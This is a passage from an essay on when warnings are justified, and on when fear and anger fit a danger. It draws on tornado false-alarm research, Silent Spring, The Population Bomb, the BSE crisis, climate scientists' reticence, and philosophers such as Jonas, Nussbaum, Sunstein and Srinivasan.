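If F is 1 and M is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Suppose the town has 100 storms, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a flood. If the mayor warns every time, there will be about 90 false alarms, for a total loss of 90. If she never warns, about ten floods will catch people unprepared, for a total loss of 190. She should warn every time, even though about nine in ten of her warnings will be false alarms and anyone who counts only those will think she is bad at her job.

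She can use the rule to decide when to speak, but it doesn't justify exaggeration. If the chance of a flood is 10 percent, she can reasonably tell people to leave, but she would misinform them if she said the flood was certain.

M also depends on what people can do with the warning. If only half the damage is preventable, M falls to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5 percent. For the gas heater, where the chance of a leak is one in 1,000, a notice is worth sending if a leak does more than 999 times as much harm as fitting a valve unnecessarily. The notice easily passes that test, because a leak could kill a family and fitting the valve takes half an hour.

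The rule is hard to use when M is enormous. If a miss does 999,999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody can tell that from a one-in-ten-million chance for an event that has never happened. The rule would then justify a warning about almost any catastrophe someone could describe.

It also leaves out the effect of each warning on later ones. A false alarm may make people less willing to listen next time, and the mayor should count that loss of credibility as part of F. If the loss adds 1 to F, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 2/21, or about 9.5 percent, and it rises further if people stop listening more quickly. But a miss can also damage her credibility, which raises M and lowers the threshold.

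### The cry-wolf effect

Tornado warnings offer a good test because American forecasters issue many of them and record what follows. In the 2000s, about three-quarters were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where that share was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

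False alarms had about as large an effect on casualties as how much notice people got. Simmons and Sutter inferred that the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by warning people more or less readily than it already did. Forecasters have since become less ready to warn, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, but Simmons told the newspaper there was merit in reducing false alarms.

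Warning fewer people at a time also reduces the cost. Until 2007, a tornado warning covered a whole county. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004, and valued that time at $2.7 billion a year. The Weather Service now draws its warnings around the storm, so a false alarm disturbs fewer people.

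A survey in the southeastern United States casts doubt on the cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and that their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to their county's actual ratio. The actual ratio also did not predict whether they took shelter or other precautions. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

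If people don't know how often their local warnings are false, false alarms are unlikely to have taught them to ignore the sirens. The places with many false alarms may instead have tornadoes that are harder to forecast and deadlier for some other reason. But a survey of what people say they do could easily miss the few who stay in bed and are most likely to die.

An experiment avoids both problems but is less realistic. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice over a series of nights. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate.

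The same experiment suggested a remedy, which is to state the probability of ice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included it. This makes sense if people judge a forecaster by whether her statements turn out to be true. A mild morning makes a flat warning of ice look wrong, but it is consistent with a 30 percent chance of ice. People can also use the probability to decide when precautions are worthwhile for them. A hospital may want to salt its car park at a 10 percent chance of ice, and a golf club only at 60 percent.

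### *Silent Spring*

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson warned that farmers and officials were spraying DDT and other synthetic pesticides with little idea of what else the chemicals would kill. She opened with a fable about an American town where the birds have vanished and children suddenly sicken and die. She then told readers that the town did not exist, but that each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere.

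*Time* called Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* an "emotional and inaccurate outburst" and worried that it would alarm people without technical training. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist who spoke for the pesticide industry, said that following Carson's teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. The bacteriologist Ira Baldwin made a better objection in *Science*. He admired the writing but compared the book to a prosecutor's plea, because Carson described the damage from pesticides and left out most of their benefits to harvests and public health.

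Rachel Carson's critics were also willing to frighten people. The chemical company Monsanto published a parody, "The Desolate Year", in which insects overrun an America that has given up pesticides. But Carson objected to the indiscriminate use of chemical insecticides, and wrote that she did not oppose all use of them.

President Kennedy asked his Science Advisory Committee to look into the matter. In May 1963 the committee reported that the country needed pesticides to maintain its food supply and control disease, but that scientists knew too little about their long-term effects. It recommended that the government aim to eliminate the use of persistent toxic pesticides, which remain in soil and animals for years. It also observed that people had generally been unaware that pesticides were toxic until Carson's book appeared.

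Rachel Carson's claims about birds have held up well. She reported that eagles were failing to raise young where DDT was in use, and in 1967 a British researcher showed that the eggshells of birds of prey had become thinner. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Bald eagles outside Alaska increased from about 400 breeding pairs in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007, though legal protection also helped.

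Carson's claims about cancer have held up less well. She suggested that synthetic chemicals caused much of the rise in the disease, and told of a woman who sprayed her cellar to kill spiders and soon died of leukaemia. One such death is very weak evidence. Researchers now attribute most of the rise in cancer deaths in those decades to smoking, which Carson barely discussed, and to longer lives. DDT may nevertheless cause some cancers. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably" carcinogenic, on limited evidence from human studies.

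Some later critics have blamed Carson for millions of deaths from malaria. But the American ban on DDT did not stop other countries from using it against mosquitoes, and she had warned, correctly, that heavy spraying would breed resistant insects.

Carson wrote about dying birds and cancer with equal feeling, so readers in 1962 could not have judged from her tone which chapters to trust. They would have done better to ask how many cases she had and whether she had anything to compare them with.

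### *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that no emergency programme could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold about two million copies.

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed many people over the next two decades, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell from roughly 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 9 in 1990, while the population kept growing. Ehrlich had underestimated how fast farmers could adopt new varieties of wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972.

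Ehrlich said that he came to understand overpopulation emotionally during a taxi ride through Delhi on a hot night, when he saw people eating, washing and sleeping in the street. The journalist Charles Mann later pointed out that Delhi had about 2.8 million inhabitants at the time, while Paris had about 8 million. Ehrlich had seen poverty and recent migrants from the countryside, neither of which shows that a country has too many people for its food supply.

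A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, because people avoid the harm. The book could be defended on these grounds if it frightened governments into preventing the famines it predicted. But Ehrlich had written that it was too late for any programme to prevent mass starvation, so his forecast would still have been wrong. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, argued that its scenarios were never meant as predictions. That is a fair description of the stories in the middle of the book, which he labelled as scenarios, but not of the opening page.

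The better defence is that the risk of famine was above the threshold for a warning. India had just had two severe droughts and depended on American grain, so a reader in 1968 might sensibly have put the chance of a vast famine at 10 or 20 percent. With hundreds of millions of lives at stake, that chance would have justified a loud warning and heavy spending on agriculture, but Ehrlich was wrong to present the famine as certain.

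His certainty also affected the remedies he recommended. He thought rich countries should stop sending food to those that had no hope of feeding themselves, and he regretted that the United States had not backed a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children. Withholding grain from India might look necessary if famine were certain, but if the chance of famine were 20 percent, it would more likely kill people who could have lived. In 1976 and 1977, India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under threat or pressure. It is unclear how much the book contributed to this, since India had run its own family-planning programme since 1952 and foreign lenders were also pressing it to control population.

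### "No conceivable risk"

British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. A similar disease of sheep, scrapie, had never been known to infect humans. In 1989 a scientific working party told the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

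Infection seemed unlikely but M was very large, so the rule recommends precautions. The government took some in 1989, when it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and certain other organs from human food. Its public message was less cautious. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease, which is always fatal, has killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, spent more than two years examining what had gone wrong. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that officials had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE behaved differently from scrapie. But they never told the public that human infection now seemed more likely. They kept saying that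 beef was safe, sometimes without explaining that its safety depended on the ban on certain cattle organs in food. People reasonably concluded that BSE could not infect them, and felt betrayed in 1996.

In this case, ministers gave people a false belief with a statement they could defend as accurate. To an official, "beef is safe" meant that it was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the spinal cord properly. Some ministers also made indefensible claims. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that the former health secretary Stephen Dorrell admitted he was wrong to say there was "no conceivable risk from beef".

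The inquiry found that ministers and civil servants wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, a policy it called "sedation", and that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. It did not accuse the government of lying. Many officials could see a risk but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen, according to the report as quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*. The inquiry recommended that scientific advisers not tone down their assessments for fear of alarming people.

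More candour might not have saved many lives, since many of the victims probably ate infected meat before the ban on organs, when nobody knew of the danger. But it would have let families decide for themselves whether cheap mince was worth a small chance of a fatal disease. It might also have made the government more credible in 1996, when it needed people to believe that the remaining beef was safe.

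### Why climate scientists may understate

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared past projections with what happened and argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Opponents of climate policy have long accused them of alarmism. Scientists who want people to take a danger seriously would seem to have a motive to alarm the public, whereas ministers with an industry to protect have an obvious motive to reassure it.

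Most of their evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had predicted, and no IPCC projection included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. But warming itself was about as fast as projected, and the panel's conclusions on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later group of experts. Its first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming.

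The IPCC's 2007 report shows how caution can mislead. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The panel decided that it knew too little to predict how the ice would flow, and assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant. It projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and explained what it had left out. It considered presenting these figures as a probable lower bound but did not. Hansen (2007) complained in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that news reports took the numbers as a sign that the danger had shrunk.

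James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, thought his colleagues were more worried than they admitted in public. A lawyer for the car industry once challenged him in court to name a glaciologist who agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He could not think of one, though several had told him privately that they were concerned. He also described a "John Mercer effect", named after a scientist who warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice could collapse. Hansen noticed that people treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative, and believed that scientists who played down the danger found it easier to get research money. He admitted that he could not prove any of this.

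Hansen supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of 5.11 metres after nine decades. He chose the doubling time as an illustration, but called a rise of several metres within about a century a near certainty if emissions kept growing. In 2021 the IPCC's likely ranges for 2100 ran from 0.28 metres with very low emissions to 1.01 metres with very high ones, and it said that it could not rule out 2 metres. The top of the IPCC's 2007 range therefore does seem to have been too low, but the 2021 assessment gives little support to a rise of five metres.

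Brysse and colleagues attribute the bias partly to scientists' values. Scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, so they hold a dramatic result to a higher standard of proof than a dull one. By convention, they also work harder to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there than to avoid missing one that is. A scientist who won't issue a warning until she is 95 percent sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. That may suit a journal article, where a false result can waste other researchers' time, but for the mayor a miss was worse than a false alarm.

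Attacks from outside also push scientists toward understatement. In February 1992, NASA scientists who had found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic to serve an environmental agenda, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe ozone loss did occur over the Arctic in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that climate assessment scientists' best guesses were often worse than what they published, because they feared crying wolf.

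The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for a general bias "weak tea". He thought the examples showed that scientists prefer things they can calculate to things they can only describe, rather than that they dislike drama. He also named researchers who had willingly predicted that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, by extending a curve with no physical basis. A reader called Stefan replied that such people were exceptions and that documents written by consensus tend to settle on what everybody can accept.

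A recent check supports Schmidt on the size of the problem. The IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the panel underestimated how much melting ice sheets would add by more than 2 centimetres, and the total was nearly right because it overestimated something else. The error on ice fits both the least-drama theory and the simpler explanation that nobody in 1996 understood how warm water destabilises an ice sheet from below. We would need to know what the scientists privately expected at the time to decide between them, and the only evidence of that is a few interviews like Shanklin's.

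### Officials' fear of panic

Mackie (2016) pointed out in *‘Deaf Ears’* that emergency officials often fear being accused of causing panic and worry that people will tire of repeated warnings, so they may play down a flood or bushfire or delay the announcement.

Sociologists have found little reason to fear panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963, studied behaviour in disasters for half a century. He found that people very rarely flee without thinking. They usually look for their families and help strangers, and a more common problem is that they take too long to believe the warning. In his account, people panic only if they think that they are in immediate danger, that their escape route is closing and that nobody will help them. After a nightclub fire in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977, survivors' statements showed that most of the crowd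 had left in an orderly way and many had stopped to help others. The quiet telephone lines after *The Day After* fit the same pattern.

In "Elites and Panic" (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess asked why the belief survives. They argued that although people almost always accuse the general public of panicking, those in charge can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, rumours of murder and mass looting spread, and the mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue and go after looters. Most of the reported murders had not happened.

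An official who expects panic will set her threshold too high. Suppose F is really 1 and M is 19, but she sets F at 6 because she imagines that a false alarm would also cause a stampede. Her threshold is then 6/25, or 24 percent, instead of 1/20, or 5 percent, and she will say nothing about a flood that has a 10 percent chance of happening.

This research is limited because most of it concerns sudden physical dangers such as fires, floods and earthquakes, which people can see and which end fairly soon. Frightened people can also do harm without panicking. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles, a few thousand people in all, to leave. Well over 100,000 people left. Leaving was hardly irrational, since they had heard confused reports about a danger they could not see. But an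 official who plans for a small evacuation still has to allow for a large one, and she would be right to include such harm in F if she has evidence for it.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climatologist Stephen Schneider described the problem from the scientist's side in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. Critics have ever since quoted one sentence, in which he said that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". On its own, the sentence reads as advice to mislead the public.

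In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, Schneider first said that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He spoke of scary scenarios when explaining that this requires broad public support, and therefore a lot of media coverage. He called the conflict a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, and added, "I hope that means being both."

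In context, Schneider was describing a pressure and hoping that scientists could resist it. He later explained that he had been complaining about journalism that gives a scientist only a few seconds, too little time to present either the caveats or the full range of dangers. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books for anyone who wanted the details.

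His critics are still partly right. A balance between honesty and effectiveness suggests that a scientist might give up a little of one to get more of the other, and in his last sentence he expresses a hope without explaining how to fulfil it. The road-salting experiment is somewhat encouraging, because including the doubts made the warning more effective. A scientist with ten seconds can say "a one in ten chance", which is frightening enough if the outcome is bad enough. But she can't be sure that her audience will take in the number, because strong feelings distort people's sense of probability.

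If fear makes people give up, as some researchers believe, then a scientist who cares about results will be tempted to make the future sound better than she expects. Schmidt called this a reverse double ethical bind. He doubted that many of his colleagues were acting on this temptation. He also thought scientists who make the future sound better or worse than they expect are mostly wasting their effort, since none of them can be sure what effect their words will have.

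## When fear and agitation fit the danger

When a scientist makes the future sound worse than she expects so that people will act, she is using their fear as a means to an end. But people also judge fear by whether it is correct. A parent who tells a child that there is no monster under the bed means that he has nothing to be afraid of, whether or not his fear would keep him awake.

### Three questions about one fear

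In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that people may mean several different things when they call an emotion "appropriate". Someone who calls fear appropriate may mean that it is fitting because the thing feared is dangerous, that it is useful, or that it is morally good to feel, as when a decent person fears for somebody else.

Fear can fit a danger even when it is harmful or when someone has a moral reason not to feel it. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely. Her fear is still fitting if her air is running out. Similarly, a father on a plane with a failing engine may owe it to his daughter not to be afraid, even though fear would fit the danger.

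The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. D'Arms gave an example in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*: if somebody makes a cutting joke about your friend, perhaps you should be angry rather than amused, but the joke may still be funny.

People make a similar mistake about usefulness when they argue over warnings. "Don't be alarmist" can mean that the danger is smaller than claimed, which requires evidence about the hazard, or that frightened people will give up or behave badly, which requires studies of people. Someone who starts by making the second claim can easily end up making the first. In the BSE crisis, the threat to British beef exports was a reason to want people calm, but it was not evidence about whether they could catch the disease. Campaigners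 can make the opposite error and conclude that a danger must be great because they need people to fear it.

The effects of fear occasionally bear on whether it fits the danger. If enough customers fear that a sound bank will fail, they will withdraw their savings, and the bank may fail as a result. Moral criticism of a fear can also be relevant to whether it is fitting. The moralistic fallacy is to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it is wrong to feel it, and the philosopher Vida Yao disputes how much moral criticism commits this fallacy. If a man is afraid of his new neighbours because of their religion, a critic who calls his fear unjust may also be pointing out, correctly, that they are no threat to him.

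### How much fear a danger deserves

An emotion can be directed at the right thing and still be too strong or too weak. A natural rule is that fear should be proportional to a harm's probability multiplied by its size. We can test this rule on an imaginary town of 10,000 people with two hazards.

| Hazard | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level crossing | Certain | 1 | 1 |
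| A dam above the town | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Each hazard gives every resident a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, so by the rule residents should fear the two equally. That seems right for a resident who cares only about her own survival. But if the dam bursts, her children will die with her, and nobody will be left to bury the dead or reopen the school. Counting these losses as extra harm would make the two hazards unequal, and somebody would have to decide how much worse it is to lose a town than to lose 10,000 people in separate accidents.

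The crossing may not call for fear, at least from the town council. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, takes fear to be about an uncertain harm to something a person values. He suggests that a harm that is sure to come calls for dread or despair instead, though he admits this is controversial. Each resident can fear being this year's victim, but the council knows that somebody will be, so it might more fittingly feel sorrow, or shame at not having built a bridge.

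Very small probabilities cause a different problem for the rule. You can choke on a cherry, so the rule implies that a cherry deserves a little fear. D'Arms thinks that calling cherries dangerous would make the word trivial. He told Scarantino that a rational alien without emotions would understand probabilities and harms, but would be puzzled that people single out some of them as dangers. In D'Arms's view, calling something dangerous means saying it is harmful enough and likely enough to merit fear. Two parents can therefore agree on how often heading a football causes concussion and how bad concussion is, but still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children. Likewise, someone who calls a warning alarmist may accept every estimate in it.

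However, a threshold for fear can lead people to ignore small risks that add up to a serious one. If a resident faces 10,000 separate hazards, each with a one in 100 million chance of killing her this year, their combined risk is about the same as the dam's. She would ignore them all because each is far too small to merit fear, when she would do better to add them up.

For very large harms, the rule requires more fear than seems right, or than anyone can feel. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000. Under the rule, this deserves more fear than the certain destruction of a town of 5,000, which many people will find hard to accept. Or suppose a one in ten chance of a single death deserves one unit of fear, and nobody can feel more than 100 units. A one in ten chance of 1,000 deaths would then deserve 1,000 units. It is easier to defend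 the weaker rule that people shouldn't fear a greater danger less than a smaller one.

Fear also doesn't last. In *Labile Fear*, the philosopher Colin McGinn describes it as an emotion that starts and stops quickly, so that even someone with a phobia isn't troubled all day by a thing that is safely out of reach. But the danger from the dam is constant, and its chance of bursting adds up to about 0.4 percent over forty years. If fear of it is fitting on the first day, it is presumably fitting on every day after that. A resident who was afraid the whole time would spoil forty years of her life, which is a good objection to the usefulness of her fear, though not to its fit. It seems more reasonable to expect a lasting concern, so that she is alarmed when inspectors find a crack and votes to pay for the repairs.

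Whether fear fits a danger may also depend on whether people can handle it. In *Fear beyond danger*, de Vignemont (2024) argues that fear is a response to being unsafe, which depends on both how dangerous a thing is and whether it is under control. A trained handler and a hiker may face the same snake, but only the hiker is unsafe. If this is right, a notice about a faulty heater that doesn't mention the free valve leaves owners not only helpless but also more afraid than their situation merits, because they could easily make themselves safe.

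It is also unclear whose probability should count. In Blatter's main example, your broker calls to say the stock market has crashed, and your phone dies before she can say more. You have either lost your money already or you haven't, so strictly speaking there is no remaining chance of losing it, but it would still be reasonable to be afraid. Philosophers usually handle such cases by distinguishing fitting fear, which requires a real danger, from warranted fear, which requires good reason to think there is one. Blatter points out that this doesn't help if you know the matter is already settled. He proposes that fear is warranted when your evidence justifies some confidence that the harm has happened or will happen.

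By his standard, an owner can be warranted in fearing a sound heater, because she can't tell that it's sound. Someone who writes a warning can't know more than the evidence shows, so warranted fear is the most they can responsibly aim for. If they achieve it, they haven't been alarmist, even towards owners whose heaters never leak.

### The case for fear as a source of knowledge

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should try to feel afraid of the harm technology may do. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier moral philosophers could concentrate on how people treat those around them, because human power did not reach much further. Modern technology can ruin the lives of people born centuries from now. Anyone can see, on reflection, that they owe these people something, but Jonas thought that people do not act on a duty unless they feel its force, and distant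 strangers arouse little feeling. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine the harm they may be causing, and a second duty to summon a fear that matches it.

Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear", and Ferguson traces the first word to the Greek for discovery. Jonas thought people recognise evil more easily than good, and often don't know what they value until they might lose it. He wrote that philosophers must therefore "consult our fears prior to our wishes" to learn what people cherish. He did not think fear proves anything about the size of a danger, and said that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared". A reader horrified by Rachel Carson's town without birds has learned how much birds matter to her, but she still has to find out whether pesticides are killing them.

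Some philosophers doubt that people learn about danger from fear, because they think a person must notice a danger before she can fear it. Even if they are right, this does not undermine Jonas's main claim, which is about discovering what one values.

Jonas considered slow environmental ruin a greater threat than nuclear war, but Günther Anders, a philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote about the bomb. In "Theses for the Atomic Age" (1962), he called his contemporaries "inverted Utopians" because Utopians imagine a world they cannot make, whereas people with nuclear weapons had made something whose effects they could not imagine. Anders believed that some events are too big to produce any reaction, so people can mourn one death but not 100,000. Psychologists later treated this numbness as a fact about the mind, but Anders saw it as a failing that people should overcome by stretching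 their imaginations. He urged readers to have the courage to be afraid, to frighten their neighbours as well, and to fear for future generations. He hoped this fear would drive them into the streets rather than into shelters.

Anders did not show that people can enlarge their feelings in this way, and the experiments on refugees and pandas suggest it would be difficult. But his argument requires only enough fear to make people act, not fear in proportion to 100,000 deaths.

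In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the ethicist Sabine Roeser argues more broadly that emotions help people notice moral features of a risk that experts leave out when they multiply probability by harm, such as who benefits from it and whether those in danger agreed to it. Suppose the dam supplies electricity only to a rich city far away, while the townspeople use the level crossing every day. The expected deaths are equal, but residents who resent the dam more have noticed a real difference. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, and thinks people can use one to correct another. For example, sympathy for people in the next valley might restrain a resident who wants to move the dam there. Her argument works better for indignation and sympathy than for fear, because a resident could fear the dam without noticing anything unfair about it.

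When experts disagree about a hazard, anxiety may be more fitting than fear. In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth describes anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a possible threat or about what one ought to do. He thinks it is often valuable because it makes people stop, look for information and reconsider. The research on anxious citizens partly supports him. They do look for information, but they tend to choose threatening stories.

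### The case against fear

The ancient Stoics thought that fear is never fitting. They held that to be afraid is to judge that something bad is coming, and that only defects in one's own character are truly bad, not illness, poverty or death. Few people now accept this, and a parent whose child might drown in a flood has no reason to. But Seneca, a Roman Stoic, gave advice that doesn't depend on this view. He told his friend Lucilius that people suffer more in imagination than in reality, and that he should check whether he had any evidence for the troubles he expected. Someone who follows this advice will still be afraid when there is good evidence of danger.

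The Stoics held that a wise person could be cautious without being afraid. *Be Not Afraid* (Paytas, 2021) defends a similar ideal. Paytas counts a desire to avoid an apparent danger as fear only if the desire persists when a person judges that she ought to face the danger. A heater owner who sensibly orders the valve isn't afraid in this sense. She would be afraid if she still couldn't bring herself to sleep in the house after the engineer had fitted the valve. Fear defined this way is always a defect because it interferes with acting on one's own judgement. But Jonas and Anders wanted people to feel strongly enough to do what they already judged to be right, and Paytas's argument doesn't count against that feeling, even if one calls it fear.

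Martha Nussbaum objected to fear on political grounds. In *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018), written after Donald Trump's election in 2016, she began with a helpless baby, who can survive only by making other people serve it, like a small monarch. She argued that adults' fear keeps some of this self-absorption. Frightened citizens think mainly of themselves and those close to them, look for somebody to blame and want a strong leader to protect them. Fear also makes it harder for citizens to trust one another, as they must in a democracy.

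Nussbaum accepted that people need fear to avoid danger. Her criticisms are mostly about how fear affects citizens and their character, so they can't show that any particular fear is unfitting. These criticisms are more serious for anyone who wants to spread fear. Jonas hoped for an "unselfish fear" on behalf of future generations, and parents who fear for their children show that fear need not be selfish. Nussbaum could reply that most parents are far more afraid for their own children than for anyone else's.

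Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) challenges the idea that fear is a good guide to policy. There is evidence that emotion distorts judgements of probability, and Sunstein argued that fear also makes people notice some dangers and overlook others. He criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harms without waiting for proof. He thought that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, since allowing a pesticide may poison birds and banning it may reduce harvests. In his view, people think the principle favours one option only because they fear one of these outcomes and have forgotten the other.

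This is a problem for Jonas, who held that prophecies of doom should carry more weight than prophecies of bliss. In the 1960s Carson predicted doom from chemicals and Paul Ehrlich predicted doom from famine, and Jonas's rule could not have settled a conflict between the two predictions. But Sunstein and Jonas disagree less than one might expect about potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein made an exception for these, proposing an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" under which governments should take special care to avoid the worst outcomes as long as the precautions are not too costly or dangerous themselves.

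### Anger that is apt and does no good

Campaigners who agitate, or stir the public to act, often want people to be angry as well as afraid. The common objection is that anger only makes things worse. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) opens with a famous version of this objection, from a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union. The novelist James Baldwin argued that America had built its prosperity on the labour and suffering of Black people. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr., did not deny the injustice, but asked what good it would do to dwell on it and warned that white people would fight if it came to a confrontation.

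Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger is generally counterproductive, but she denies that this settles whether to be angry. An unfaithful lover might tell you not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more. Even if he is right, he has ignored your reason for being angry and given you another one.

In her account, anger is apt only if someone has done a real moral wrong and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. An owner whose heater leaked can be aptly angry if she learns that the makers hid the fault, but not if they found it last week and told everyone the next day. Lifelong fury over a salesman's white lie wouldn't be apt either, because it would be out of proportion.

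Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A person who knew about every injustice and always did the right thing, but felt nothing, would be missing something. So when anger is apt but harmful, victims of injustice have to choose between improving their situation and feeling the anger it merits. Srinivasan calls this predicament an "affective injustice" and thinks it is a wrong in itself. She doesn't claim that victims should always choose anger, but she says that people who tell them to calm down have to explain why usefulness should always come first. She also thinks that when violence is wrong, it is wrong because it breaks a moral rule and not because of its effects, so defending apt anger doesn't mean defending violence.

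One reply is that anger is never apt. Nussbaum argued in earlier work that anger includes a wish to make the offender suffer, which either rests on the false belief that revenge undoes the harm or is a desire to humble him. She made an exception for "Transition-Anger", which looks ahead to putting things right. Srinivasan answers that many angry people don't want revenge, but want the person who hurt them to recognise what he did. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, goes further and argues that the demand for Transition-Anger is itself an affective injustice. By contrast, Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that judging wrongdoing accurately is good, but denies that this is enough to justify anger.

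Srinivasan's argument is weaker when applied to fear. Anger is partly about something already done, so it can make sense even when nothing can be changed. Fear is about avoiding harm, so the diver's fear defeats its purpose if it makes her more likely to drown. "Your fear will make things worse" is therefore a better reason to calm down than "your anger will make things worse", though neither shows that the danger or the wrong is imaginary. Fear that doesn't help may still have some value. A mother who took every precaution for a sick child but felt nothing at the thought of losing him would strike most people as lacking something.

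### Moving people and manipulating them

Srinivasan was also uneasy about people who tell victims to stay angry, because they may be using those victims for a political cause. The same worry applies to anyone who tries to frighten an audience. At the World Economic Forum in 2019, the climate activist Greta Thunberg told the delegates "I want you to panic", and then that she wanted them to act. She also said the house was on fire, which meant that fear was fitting. Ferguson thinks she was also demanding that the delegates feel afraid.

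Demanding that people feel afraid seems unreasonable, because they can't become afraid at will. Ferguson answers that Jonas, at least, was asking people to picture the future deliberately and let the picture affect them, which they can do. He describes this as choosing to "inflame" one's own feelings. In the sense used here, it would be inflaming only if the fear went beyond what the evidence supports, and a person who forms the picture herself is well placed to check whether it does.

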